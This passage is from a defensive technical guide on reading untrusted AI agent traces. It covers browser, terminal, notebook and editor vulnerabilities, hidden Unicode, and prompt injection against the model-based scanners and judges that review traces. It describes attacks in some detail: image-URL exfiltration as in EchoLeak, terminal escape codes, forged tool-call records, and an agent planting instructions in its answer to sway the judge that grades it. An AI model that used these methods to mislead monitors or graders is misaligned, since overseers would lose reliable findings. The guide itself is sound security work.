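3. JavaScript in the page adds the string to what Ana sees.

The outcome depends on how the JavaScript inserts the string in the third step. If it assigns the string to an element's `textContent` property, the browser shows every character, including the angle brackets. If it uses `innerHTML`, the browser parses the string as HTML and creates the elements it describes. Those elements can include attributes that run a script, for example when an image fails to load. Running a script from an untrusted string in this way is called cross-site scripting, or XSS.

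Developers often have a good reason to use `innerHTML`, such as turning a file name into a link, especially in stack traces, the lists of function calls that programs print when they fail. According to Grafana Labs' *XSS in Grafana Explore stack trace* (2026), the trace view in Grafana, a tool for monitoring applications, could render stack traces as raw HTML, so a script in the stack trace field would run in the reader's browser. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-41117, appeared to affect only data sources that used the HTTP interface of Jaeger, a tracing system. Grafana Labs rated its severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. The attacker needed no account, but the attack was complex and required a user to open the trace. Versions 12.2.4+security-01 and 12.3.2+security-01 contain the fix.

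Ana's group reads traces from agents that visited unknown websites, and any of those sites could have supplied the text of an error message. A team that monitors only its own applications might consider such an attack unlikely.

Attachments can cause the same problem. In ClearML, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, users could add a sample image by giving its web address. HiddenLayer's *Web Server Renders User HTML Leading to XSS* (2024) reports that if the address ended in `.html`, ClearML fetched the page, marked it as safe and displayed it. The page's scripts then ran in the browser of anyone who viewed the samples.

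### What a script gains from the viewer's login

Browsers keep sites apart by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port. A script that gets into the viewer's page runs with the viewer's origin. It can send any request the page could send, and the browser attaches Ana's login, so the script doesn't need her password.

The damage a script can do depends on what the viewer's server can do. Jupyter Notebook is among the more dangerous viewers because it runs analysis code and shows the results in a browser. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Jupyterlab/Help-Extension package* (2026) describes how an attacker who stole its login token could read and change all the user's files, run code and open terminals. A viewer with read-only access to one archive's database would give a script only that archive's traces. If Ana starts Inspect View in the project folder, a script could request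 the group's own logs too.

Publishing logs can put them on the same origin as other pages. Inspect can bundle the viewer and a set of logs into a folder of static files, which AISI suggests putting on a service such as GitHub Pages. All the project sites under one GitHub Pages account normally share an origin, so a script in a published trace could act on the account's other pages. A bundle of untrusted logs should therefore have its own host name.

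### Defences in the browser

The safest way to display a trace is as plain text. The viewer inserts every field into the page through `textContent`, so the browser creates no HTML elements from it. Tables, headings and code blocks, which models write often, then appear as raw Markdown, with symbols such as `#` and `*` in place of formatting. This is tolerable for tool results and metadata but makes long answers tiring to read.

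A viewer can convert the Markdown to HTML and then run it through a sanitiser, which keeps only the elements and attributes on an allowlist. Paragraphs, lists, tables and code are enough for most model output. The sanitiser should remove images, forms, styles and any raw HTML that was in the Markdown. The allowlist has to suit the page that displays the trace, because the viewer's own JavaScript may act on attributes that the browser ignores.

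A content security policy limits the damage if the sanitiser misses something. It is a header that the server sends with the page, and the browser enforces it. This one would suit a trace viewer:

```
default-src 'none';
script-src 'self';
style-src 'self';
img-src 'self';
connect-src 'self';
frame-src https://traces.example.net;
form-action 'none';
base-uri 'none';
frame-ancestors 'none'
```

| Line | Effect |
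|---|---|
| `default-src 'none'` | The page can't load fonts, video or any other type of content that a later line doesn't allow |
| `script-src 'self'` | Scripts load only from the viewer's own origin, and scripts written into the page or its attributes don't run |
| `style-src 'self'` | A trace can't add styles that hide or cover parts of the page |
| `img-src 'self'` | The browser doesn't fetch images from other sites |
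| `connect-src 'self'` | Scripts can send background requests only to the viewer's server |
| `frame-src https://traces.example.net` | Frames can show pages only from the address set aside for attached files |
| `form-action 'none'` | A fake login form in a trace can't submit anything |
| `base-uri 'none'` | A trace can't change where the page's relative links lead |
| `frame-ancestors 'none'` | Another site can't put the viewer in a frame and trick Ana into clicking on it |

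The word `'self'` covers everything from the viewer's origin. If the viewer serves attached files from there, the browser treats a hostile JavaScript attachment as one of the viewer's own scripts. The policy also doesn't stop the browser from opening another page, so a link that Ana clicks can still carry data out in its address. If the viewer sends no policy, the group can add the header with a small proxy in front of the viewer.

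Sometimes Ana will want to see an attached web page as the agent left it. The viewer can display the page in an iframe with the `sandbox` attribute. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the HTML standard, specifies that the browser gives the page a unique origin and blocks its scripts and forms. Developers can lift these restrictions one at a time. But if the page comes from the viewer's own origin, allowing it both to run scripts and to keep that origin defeats the sandbox, because the page can remove the attribute and reload itself.

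WHATWG also advises serving hostile files from a separate domain, in case someone opens one directly instead of in the frame. JupyterLab, a newer program that opens the same documents as Jupyter Notebook, had a related fault involving SVG images, which can contain scripts. If a user opened a crafted SVG in the image viewer and then in a new tab, its script could run with JupyterLab's origin and execute code on JupyterLab's server, according to the CVE Program's *Image viewer in JupyterLab allows XSS when opening malicious image* (2026). Ana's workers avoid this by returning images as pixels.

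A sandboxed frame can still load remote images, so the pages on the separate domain need a content security policy of their own.

### Remote images and links

A Markdown image is text that contains a web address. The browser fetches the image as soon as the page appears, which sends the address's owner a request that includes any secret written into the address. This happens even if no script runs and nobody clicks.

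*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how this worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security built the attack, CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025. An outsider sent the employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot also read the email and put the confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then fetched the image.

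Microsoft had two defences on the display side, and both failed. Copilot removed links to outside sites if they were in Markdown's usual form, but it missed the reference form, in which the address appears further down the text. The content security policy blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the browser could reach the attacker's server through Teams.

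*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and knew of no attacks on customers.

A stored trace is less dangerous than Copilot in one respect, because its text is fixed and Ana's keys can't be added to an image address in it. Loading the image still reveals to the address's owner when someone opened the trace and from which network. The address can also contain data from the original run. Suppose instructions on a web page led an agent to write its task's secret files into an image address, but the agent's sandbox blocked internet access. The data wouldn't leak until an analyst opened the trace in a viewer that loads images, when the analyst's browser would send it to the address's owner. Summaries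 carry the full Copilot risk, because the model that writes them may have read many traces before it writes an address.

The simplest fix is to load no remote images. A viewer can show each image's address as text instead, which is also more useful for debugging.

Links leak data in the same way, but only when the user clicks them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Copilot that hid mailbox data in a link as invisible characters. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer rendering links.

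An attacker can also use a link to attack the viewer it opens. LangSmith's Studio page sent requests to whatever server was named in the `baseUrl` setting in its web address, so that developers could connect Studio to servers on their own machines. Studio didn't check the setting, so if a logged-in user opened a link that named an attacker's server, their browser would send that server their login token, user ID and workspace ID. The CVE Program's *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026) gives this flaw, CVE-2026-25750, a severity of 8.5. The token expired after five minutes, but until then the attacker could do anything the user could do in the workspace.

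Miggo Security, which found the flaw, points out that traces often keep the raw results of tool calls, such as customer records and source code. The CVE record describes a user clicking a malicious link, but Miggo says just visiting a hostile site was enough, because a script there could load the link. LangChain, which makes LangSmith, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It fixed its cloud service in December 2025, and organisations that run LangSmith themselves need version 0.12.71. Studio now sends requests only to servers on a list the user has approved.

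The URL of Inspect's bundled viewer also includes the name of the log to show. A viewer that works this way should accept only names from its own list of logs. Ana can reduce the risk from links in general by opening them in a separate browser profile with no logins.

### Terminals

Many analysts read traces in a terminal, with a search command or a few lines of Python. Terminals act on escape sequences, which usually start with an invisible character called ESC (number 27, or 1b in hexadecimal). The characters after it make the terminal change colour, move the cursor, clear the screen or create a link.

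Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) tested an early version of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. That version, 0.2.76, passed escape sequences from tools straight to the terminal. The testers wrote tool output that hid text in four ways:

- White text on a white background was invisible to the user, though the model read it and repeated its advice.
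- A cursor movement placed a harmless report of a security scan on top of a malicious instruction.
- A command to clear the screen removed a longer instruction, and a few blank lines made it look as if the text had simply scrolled.
- A link displayed one address and led to another.

All four would work just as well on someone reading a trace later. If the hidden text led an agent to install the wrong package, Ana would see the installation but not the reason for it.

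Models can write escape sequences too. In Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked a small command-line program to summarise a file from an attacker. Instructions in the file made the model include escape sequences in its summary, and the terminal executed them. Some sequences copied text to the clipboard. Most terminals that Rehberger tried removed the final line break from that text, but in those that kept it, pasting the text would also run it as a command. Another sequence made the Terminal app on macOS look up a domain name, which can leak data without the user clicking anything.

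Sandboxing the program that prints the text does not prevent any of this, because the terminal runs outside the sandbox. Ana's terminal has a network connection even if her worker does not.

The file format can make a log look safer than it is. JSON doesn't allow a raw ESC character inside a string, so a valid file contains the six characters `\u001b` instead, and printing the whole file doesn't send ESC to the terminal. But a script that parses the JSON and prints one field does send it, because the parser turns those six characters back into ESC.

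Trail of Bits recommends replacing every 1b byte (ESC) with a placeholder, arguing that all the sequences modern terminals recognise start with it. This stops all four of its examples but is not quite enough for reading traces. Rehberger also hid text with backspaces, which don't involve ESC, and a carriage return can make one line overwrite another. Some terminals also act on single-character codes between U+0080 and U+009F. A better filter replaces every control character except the line feed and the tab.

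For a quick look at a file, Rehberger suggests `cat -v`, which prints ESC as `^[`. It also turns accented letters and Chinese characters into codes, so it suits English logs best.

### Notebooks

A Jupyter notebook stores code along with the output from the last time someone ran it. The output can include HTML and JavaScript, so a notebook from a stranger could run a script as soon as someone opened it. Jupyter prevents this by basing trust on whether the current user produced the output.

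When a user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter computes a signature from its contents and a secret key and stores the signature in a database that only that user can write to. When the user next opens the notebook, Jupyter recomputes the signature. If it matches a stored one, Jupyter trusts the saved output and lets its scripts run. Otherwise, it sanitises the HTML and runs no JavaScript. Jupyter never trusts HTML or JavaScript in a notebook's Markdown text, whoever wrote it.

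Jupyter's trust system protects a user from a stranger's notebook, but not from a stranger's trace loaded into the user's own notebook. Jupyter trusts any output generated during a session. If the user's code loads a trace and displays a tool result as HTML, Jupyter trusts that HTML too and runs any script in it. Saving the notebook then signs the output, so the script can run again whenever the user reopens it. Users can prevent this by printing trace fields as text and never passing them to a function that displays HTML.

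The `jupyter trust` command also signs output without checking who wrote it. Groups that find the warnings annoying can share one signature database, but then one colleague's careless signature applies to everyone.

The sanitiser can fail as well. JupyterLab's own buttons can carry an attribute that names a command to run, and until 2026 the sanitiser left that attribute in untrusted output. JupyterLab ran the command named by any button on the page, without checking where the button came from. An attacker could save a fake button in a notebook that would delete files or run code with one click, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *JupyterLab's command linker attributes in HTML enable one-click command execution* (2026). The user would see the code run but might not notice the deletion. JupyterLab 4.5.7 and Notebook 7.5.6 fix this fault and a related one that let a single click expose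 the login token, according to Jupyter's *Security releases*. The new versions also have a setting, `allowCommandLinker`, that turns these buttons off completely, and a notebook server for untrusted traces should use it.

### Code editors

Analysts also open logs in code editors such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code). According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, VS Code opens unfamiliar folders in restricted mode, which turns off AI agents, the terminal, automated tasks and debugging. This mode also ignores some of the folder's settings and disables extensions that don't declare support for it.

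Trust applies to a folder and everything below it. If Ana has trusted the project folder and unpacks the stranger's archive into `./logs`, VS Code treats the archive as trusted too and shows no warning. This is another reason to keep the archive outside the project. Restricted mode can't control a malicious extension that Ana has already installed. A window with no folder open is fully trusted by default, though VS Code asks before opening a file from outside the trusted folders in it.

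Restricted mode limits what the editor does with a folder, but the editor still has to display the files. Its notebook display has failed repeatedly. Doyensec's *Visual Studio Code Jupyter Notebook RCE* (2022) reports that in 2021, VS Code's built-in notebook extension opted out of the trust protections. A malicious notebook could then run code on the reader's machine.

STAR Labs' *Breaking Out of Restricted Mode* (2025) describes a fault in VS Code versions up to 1.89.1 that closely resembles Grafana's. VS Code turned references in a saved stack trace into links. Before adding the result to the page as HTML, it checked only that the text began like a link, so an attacker could put other markup after that. The fault depended on a particular display setting, which the attacker's folder could supply even in restricted mode. Starting from this fault, STAR Labs was able to run code on the machine.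 Microsoft rated the report low severity in August 2024 because by then an attack needed a lot of help from the user, such as agreeing to save a file.

In May 2026, Microsoft fixed another fault in Visual Studio Code, in which viewing a crafted notebook bypassed a security feature. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) lists 1.119.1 as the first safe version and reports no known attacks. It doesn't name the feature. Ana is safer opening a stranger's notebook as plain text, or in an editor that runs inside a sandbox.

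### Invisible and direction-changing characters

Some characters mislead a reader even when the display behaves normally. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) that mirrors the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. Most programs don't show these characters, but a model still receives them as input.

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tried eight ways to put malicious instructions into the descriptions and messages that tools send to agents. All eight reached the model's input. Four got past a simple keyword filter, and of those only the one using Unicode tag characters was also invisible to a person reviewing the text. Rashidi simulated the reviewer's screen by deleting invisible characters, so the result applies to any program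 that draws nothing for these characters, but the test doesn't show how particular programs behave.

Other characters change the direction of text. Arabic and Hebrew run right to left, and Unicode has control characters for mixing them with left-to-right text. One of these, U+202E, forces everything after it to run right to left. If a tool result contains this character followed by the digits 91, the screen shows 19. A search for 19 finds nothing, and a script reads the number as 91.

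The group shouldn't delete all such characters. Arabic and Hebrew writers use direction marks legitimately, Persian uses an invisible character to separate letters, and the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. A hidden character may also explain an agent's behaviour. Rashidi recommends showing a visible placeholder, which keeps the evidence and adds little work for the reader.

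### Showing both the readable text and the exact characters

The most cautious viewer would escape everything and show each unusual character as a code. Ana could then be sure what the trace contains, but a long answer in Portuguese would be full of sequences like `\u00e3`, and every line break would appear as `\n`. Most people with 500 logs to read would probably switch to a more comfortable viewer and lose the protection.

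A viewer can offer two views of the same stored record. The reading view shows ordinary letters in any language, with line breaks and perhaps sanitised Markdown, and labels each control or invisible character. The exact view shows the same text with each of those characters written as a code. The table shows how each view would display some harmless examples.

| Stored text | Unsafe display | Reading view | Exact view |
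|---|---|---|---|
| `<b>passed</b>` | "passed" in bold | `<b>passed</b>` | `<b>passed</b>` |
| A Markdown image on another site | The browser contacts the site | "Image not loaded", with the address | The original Markdown |
| ESC, the code for white text, then "failed" | Nothing, on a white terminal | A label for ESC, then `[97mfailed` | `\u001b[97mfailed` |
| "hello" in tag characters | Nothing | A label: 5 hidden characters, "hello" | Five codes, starting with `\U000e0068` |
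| U+202E, then 91 | 19 | A label for the direction change, then 91 | `\u202e91` |

The labels have to look different from anything a trace can contain. If the viewer showed `[ESC]` in ordinary text, an author could type the same five characters to make a harmless passage look suspicious, or to get readers used to ignoring the label. The viewer can draw its labels as small coloured boxes, which text in a trace can't imitate as long as the viewer doesn't render the author's HTML or styles. A count at the top of each record, such as "3 hidden characters", helps Ana decide when to open the exact view.

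Text that looks safe in the browser may not be safe when Ana pastes it into a terminal, because the terminal may act on it, so the reading view's copy command should copy the labels as plain words. If she needs the exact characters, the viewer can copy them in coded form.

The exact view shows the text the worker returned after decoding the log, and that text may differ from the bytes in the file. If Ana needs the original bytes, a new worker can read part of the log and return that part as hexadecimal digits, which none of these displays treats as an instruction.

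Ana's group can get most of this without building a new viewer. The program that writes the new logs for Inspect View can replace control and invisible characters with plain-text labels, while the database keeps the original text for searches and for the exact view. These labels would be easier to imitate than coloured boxes, so Ana should check anything surprising against the database. The examples in the table also make a good test log if the image is on a server that the group controls. Opening the log in the browser, terminal, notebook and editor would take a few minutes and show which of them still act on the text they display.

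## Using a language model to read untrusted traces

Labeling hidden characters protects Ana's screen but leaves ordinary sentences unchanged. These have no effect on a browser or terminal, but they can change what a language model writes. Ana still has good reason to use a model. The archive may hold thousands of traces, and a text search for "error" finds every run containing the word, including those where the agent worked around the error and failed later for another reason.

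### How a scanner works

A Scout scanner sends a transcript to a model with a question and returns an answer of a type the analyst chose. In one of Meridian Labs' examples, the question is whether a misconfigured environment kept an agent from completing its task, and the answer must be yes or no. Other scanners can return a number, a category from a list, free text or a JSON record. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model had detected that it was being tested, and for calls to tools that the agent didn't have.

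CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, uses a longer prompt to look for cheating. It gives its reviewing models a list of known ways to cheat on a benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, followed by the transcript.

These reviewers make mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. METR (2025) tested whether models could spot runs where an agent had cheated or deliberately underperformed. The best reviewers caught about 80 to 90% of these runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. In an archive of 500 runs with 100 dishonest ones, that would mean about 20 false alarms and 10 to 20 misses. Scout can compare a scanner's answers with human labels, which is the best way to find the scanner's error rate. But if none of the labelled traces was hostile, the comparison doesn't show how the scanner handles hostile ones.

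Analysts can also write their own scanners. Meridian Labs' sample code turns the messages into numbered text, puts it between two rows of equals signs and adds the question. It then takes the first word of the reply and records a problem only if that word is "yes". A reply that begins with "Yes" in Markdown bold starts with an asterisk, so the code finds no first word and records that there was no problem. Anyone who adapts this sample should make the code record an error when it cannot parse a reply.

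The rows of equals signs are a weakness too, because anyone who writes part of a trace can type one.

### Instructions inside the evidence

A model receives the analyst's question and the trace as one sequence of text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the trace (prompt injection). Logs make such attacks easy because they record what outsiders send, whereas an attacker targeting an email assistant has to get a message into the right inbox.

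The agent that produced a trace can also plant instructions in it for the model that reads it. WebArena, a set of web tasks for testing agents, uses a model to judge some of the answers. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), its code pasted the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without separating it from the marking instructions. An agent could therefore include instructions in its answer telling the judge how to mark it, and that one judgment determined the score for the whole task.

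In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well such attacks work on a model that reads security logs. They generated artificial log entries, 60% of which recorded an attack such as a break-in attempt on a database. They injected text into each attack entry, in a field that an outsider could have written. The model, GPT-4o mini, then had to classify the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An injection succeeded if the model called the attack harmless, left it out or played it down in a summary, or advised doing nothing.

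They tried four kinds of text:

- a plain order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim to speak for the security team
- an imitation of the log's own structure, with a ready-made verdict after it
- an order made to look like encoded data

The experiment covered every combination of four kinds of order, four levels of defence and three tasks, 48 in all, with 120 hostile entries in each. The orders that looked encoded never worked. Plain orders never changed a classification and succeeded in at most 15% of the summaries. The table gives the success rates of the other two kinds.

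| Task | Added text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, and suspicious phrases removed | Marked, and answers limited to a fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify | False structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | False structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
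| Recommend | False structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the small differences mean little. Encoded-looking text failed as an attack on GPT-4o mini, which misjudged none of the entries that carried it. The high rates of misjudgement elsewhere therefore probably come from the injected text, not from a general inability to recognise attacks.

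Pandey and Bhujang report that the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. That average includes two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For the other two kinds, the rate fell from about 50% to about 24%.

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, and the corruption was hard to notice. With no defence, false structure succeeded in 96% of the summaries, but the model did not explicitly label the entry as harmless in any of them. It usually left the attack out or described it mildly, so a program that checked the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of the corruption.

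For false authority, classification was worse with fixed answers (33%) than with marked fields alone (15%). Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the choice of answers makes the model more likely to label doubtful cases "benign". This is a guess, and the permitted answers also included "suspicious", which should have taken some of those cases.

The experiment used only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and artificial logs, so its exact percentages won't carry over to a current model reading agent traces. Findings from earlier studies didn't carry over to GPT-4o mini either. Pandey and Bhujang used them to build a simulated analyst, which predicted that plain orders would change 92% of classifications when there was no defence, but with GPT-4o mini they changed none. Ana's group will learn more from planting harmless test instructions in a few of its own traces and running its own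 scanner on them.

### A misused tool or a false finding

A hostile trace can harm the group in two ways through the model that reads it. The model may misuse its access, for example by calling a tool that sends the group's other logs to a stranger. Or it may return a false finding, such as "the agent ran out of time" when the agent cheated.

The sandbox around the summarising process limits the first harm. The process can read only the chosen records and contact only the small proxy that forwards requests to the model provider, and it has no key. If an injected instruction causes the model to try to read a file outside those records, the kernel blocks the attempt.

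A sandbox doesn't prevent the second harm, because the process is only doing what the group permits, which is to read a trace and write an answer. Pandey and Bhujang assumed that their model couldn't run commands, call tools or alter the logs, so every success in their table would have been possible inside a perfect sandbox.

Many defences for agents also exclude this harm. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a system that records where each argument of a tool call came from and blocks calls that don't fit the agent's normal behaviour. The system stopped 94.3% of successful injections in two sets of tests and let through about 95% of legitimate runs. The paper excludes an injection that only makes the agent summarise an email wrongly, since there is no tool call to block.

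### Giving the reading model less

The group can still reduce both harms by limiting what it gives the model. A model needs no tools to answer a question about a trace. If a scanner has to look something up, ordinary code can do so before or after the model's turn.

The model's context, the text it receives in one request, should hold only the question, the permitted answers and the trace. A key or another project's name in the context could leak through the answer, even if the answer is only a category. A choice among six categories carries about 2.6 bits of information, so fewer than 100 hostile traces could together reveal a 40-character key through results that looked normal. Whoever wrote the traces would need to see the results to recover the key, which is quite possible if the group sends its findings back to the organisation that supplied the logs.

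Each context should contain only one trace. If Ana pastes in 20 at a time to save money, one hostile trace can change the answers for the other 19. Scout calls its scanner once per transcript, which keeps traces separate unless a user writes a scanner that combines them. Ordinary code should then compare the traces, since it can count and sort the answers without reading any of the text.

The group can also show the model less of the trace. UK AISI's *Scanners* explains that an analyst can restrict a scanner to certain kinds of message, such as those the agent wrote. Keeping only the agent's messages removes web pages and tool results, where a stranger can write most freely, but not sentences the agent copied from them. It can also hide the cause of a failure if the cause appears only in an error message.

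Finally, the model's answer should have a fixed type, such as a category and a message number, so that it can't contain a link, a terminal code or an instruction to the next model that reads the findings. A JSON record doesn't prevent this if it has a free-text field. If Ana wants an explanation, the group should store it as untrusted text and display it with the same care as the trace.

### One question passed through two models

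These limits suit a single question about each trace. Ana may also want a model to plan and carry out a longer job with tools. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing such work between a privileged model, which plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that develops this idea, the planning model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

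Suppose Ana types: "Why did the runs in this archive fail? Count the causes and send the totals to Lena." The planning model receives that request and a list of the available functions. It might write this:

```
totals = new_table()
for run in failed_runs():
    finding = ask_reader(run.text, Finding)
    save_finding(run.number, finding)
    totals.add(finding.cause)
send_message("Lena", totals)
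```

`Finding` is a type with two parts. One is a cause (missing data, tool error, refusal, out of time, wrong answer or unclear), and the other is the number of the message that best supports it. The job then runs as follows:

1. The interpreter starts the loop. For run 17, it gives the reading model the text of that run, the question and the six causes.
2. The reading model returns "tool error" and message 41.
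3. The interpreter checks that the cause is on the list and that run 17 has a message 41. It tags the finding with its source, run 17, and with the people who may see it.
4. The interpreter saves the finding and adds it to the totals, which inherit the tags.
5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter calls a policy, a short function that sees the tool, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows the message because the recipient came from Ana's request and Lena may see the totals.

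Suppose a web page in run 17 contains an instruction to send the whole archive to a stranger. The reading model can't follow it, because it has no function for sending anything and its answer can't contain an address. The planning model could send the archive, but it never receives the page.

If the page instead contains a convincing but false error message, the reading model may return "tool error" for a run that failed for another reason. The interpreter accepts this answer because it only checks that the answer is on the fixed list, not that it is true. The tag correctly gives run 17 as the source, but a correct answer would have the same tag. A hostile trace can also lead the model to answer "unclear", which leaves the run out of the totals for known causes. And because `failed_runs()` selects runs by their recorded scores, a run whose log falsely records success never reaches the reading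 model.

The tags matter more when the program uses an answer to act. If Ana had asked the system to send the totals to whoever maintained the broken tool, the program might have had to take the address from a trace. The author of a hostile trace could then have supplied their own address without changing any step of the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that two-model designs in general protect the order of the steps but not the values that pass between them. In CaMeL, a policy can block sending to any address whose tag leads back to a trace.

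Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks such rules before the program starts. It works out the paths the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, so it rejects a faulty plan before the group has paid for 500 model calls. It may also reject some safe plans, because it assumes that a loop can run any number of times.

CaMeL's tags can miss small leaks. If the program skips a step because of a test on an untrusted value, CaMeL adds no tag for the skipped step, so a value that looks clean can reveal the test's result. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of one bit per run. A plan that tests a value in every trace could leak more.

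### What the two-model design costs

Reports of CaMeL's usefulness differ widely, apparently because the tasks differ. AgentDojo tests agents on simulated email, banking and travel tasks while attackers try to inject instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, and that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and CaMeL much more secure than three simpler defences. But Sequeira and colleagues cite another benchmark, AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks. They also mention the extra time CaMeL needs to generate its programs.

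A planner that can't see the data can only handle tasks whose steps can be written in advance. Ana's request to count the causes of failure is one of these, because the same program works whatever the traces contain. "Find out what went wrong in run 17" is not, because each finding determines what to look at next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes tasks whose steps are in the untrusted data as unsolvable with the two-model design. For these, Ana can do the planning herself by reading part of the trace, asking the reading model one narrow question, and using the answer to choose the next question.

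Published tests of the design mostly involve agents that take actions, so they provide little evidence of its accuracy on traces. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor that also uses one role to read the untrusted text and another to give the verdict, but leaves that monitor out of the main comparison.

### Forged records

The most serious recent result against these designs is an attack that contains no instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) filled an untrusted field with text that imitated the record's own structure, such as the end of one email and the start of another from a different sender. An ordinary parser reads this as one email with an odd body, but a language model often reads it as two. Escaping the quotation marks, the usual remedy, doesn't solve the problem, because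 a model may treat an escaped mark, or even a dollar sign in its place, as a real boundary.

The six models Choi and colleagues tested accepted forged values in 31 to 43% of attacks on JSON records. In another test, they asked coding agents to review a proposed change to a program and merge it if it was safe. The change's description contained a forged record of a tool call that appeared to have fetched the code and returned a harmless version. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. In effect, they reviewed the forged code and then merged the real, malicious code, although by default they asked the user to confirm before merging.

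An agent's trace is a sequence of tool calls and results, so a forged entry is easy to mistake for a real one. A web page the agent reads could contain what looks like the agent's next tool call, a successful result and a passing score. A model reading the trace would then report a success that never happened, even though it had not followed any instruction in the page.

Choi and colleagues also ran 108 forgery attacks against CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as the model. The attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time without policies, 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies and never with its strict ones. Instruction attacks on the best existing defences succeeded less than 1% of the time. Strict policies help when a forged value would lead to an action, because they can forbid the action. But Ana's main result is a finding rather than an action, and every finding comes from an untrusted trace, so a policy that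 refused all values from such traces would leave the group with no findings.

A less demanding defence fits the group's design well. Choi and colleagues added six random characters to the end of every field name and told the model to trust only fields with that ending. At most 3% of the forgery attacks on JSON records then succeeded. Most models stayed nearly as accurate on ordinary questions, though Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 81% to 74%. Stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text worked about as well against the attacks, but it cut every model's accuracy by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points because it also damaged web addresses and file paths.

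In Ana's group, the program that builds the prompt writes all the field names, so it can give them a new random ending for every trace. A web page recorded weeks earlier can't contain the right ending. This protects the boundaries between fields, but it doesn't catch false statements inside a genuine tool result.

### Where the model runs

Using a hosted model means sending every trace to another company, whose safety rules may also block the work. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, its staff first tried leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the providers' safety filters, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests.

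Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Agents based on the model analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the credentials it had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers' data and the credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face's systems.

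The company advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. This is sound advice for Ana's group too, since many agent evaluations involve computer security and produce logs that look like attacks. Running the model locally costs money for hardware, and an attacker might again be able to reach the GPU driver.

Running a model locally doesn't make it harder to mislead. The attackers who wrote Hugging Face's log left decoys, and they could also have left text for a model to read. Hugging Face doesn't report testing for this.

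### METR's permission checks on scans

If an organisation works with several AI companies, its scanner may also send one company's confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations and Scout scans, checks for this before a scan starts.

By default, a model may read another model's non-public transcripts only if the same company serves both. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* explains how an administrator can record a different agreement. The administrator can open a model's transcripts to all readers or only to readers with a certain label, and can also require that the reader's provider keep no data. METR can mark a model on its own hardware as an internal reader, since no outside company receives the text. If someone enters a policy that Hawk's proxy can't interpret, no model may read those transcripts until an administrator corrects the policy.

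A second set of checks limits what the scan itself can reach. With ordinary credentials, a scan runs with the access token of the person who started it, so its code can do much of what that person can do. Hawk also offers restricted credentials, which some scans must use. According to METR, a scan with restricted credentials can call only the models it has declared. One scan that must use them is a scan that may read a private model's transcripts only because its reader is internal. Hawk refuses to start such a scan if its settings name another server for model calls or supply another provider's key. Otherwise, the scan could pass the check as an internal reader and then send the text elsewhere.

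Scans of everything a person can read are also restricted, and they accept no secrets from the user. The person lists up to nine reading models, and Hawk assigns each evaluation to the first one permitted to read it. If any imported evaluation has no permitted reader, Hawk doesn't start the scan and lists the evaluations affected. The person must then add a suitable model or exclude those evaluations by name. A scan of selected transcripts fails if it can't read all of them, so its totals can't leave any out unnoticed.

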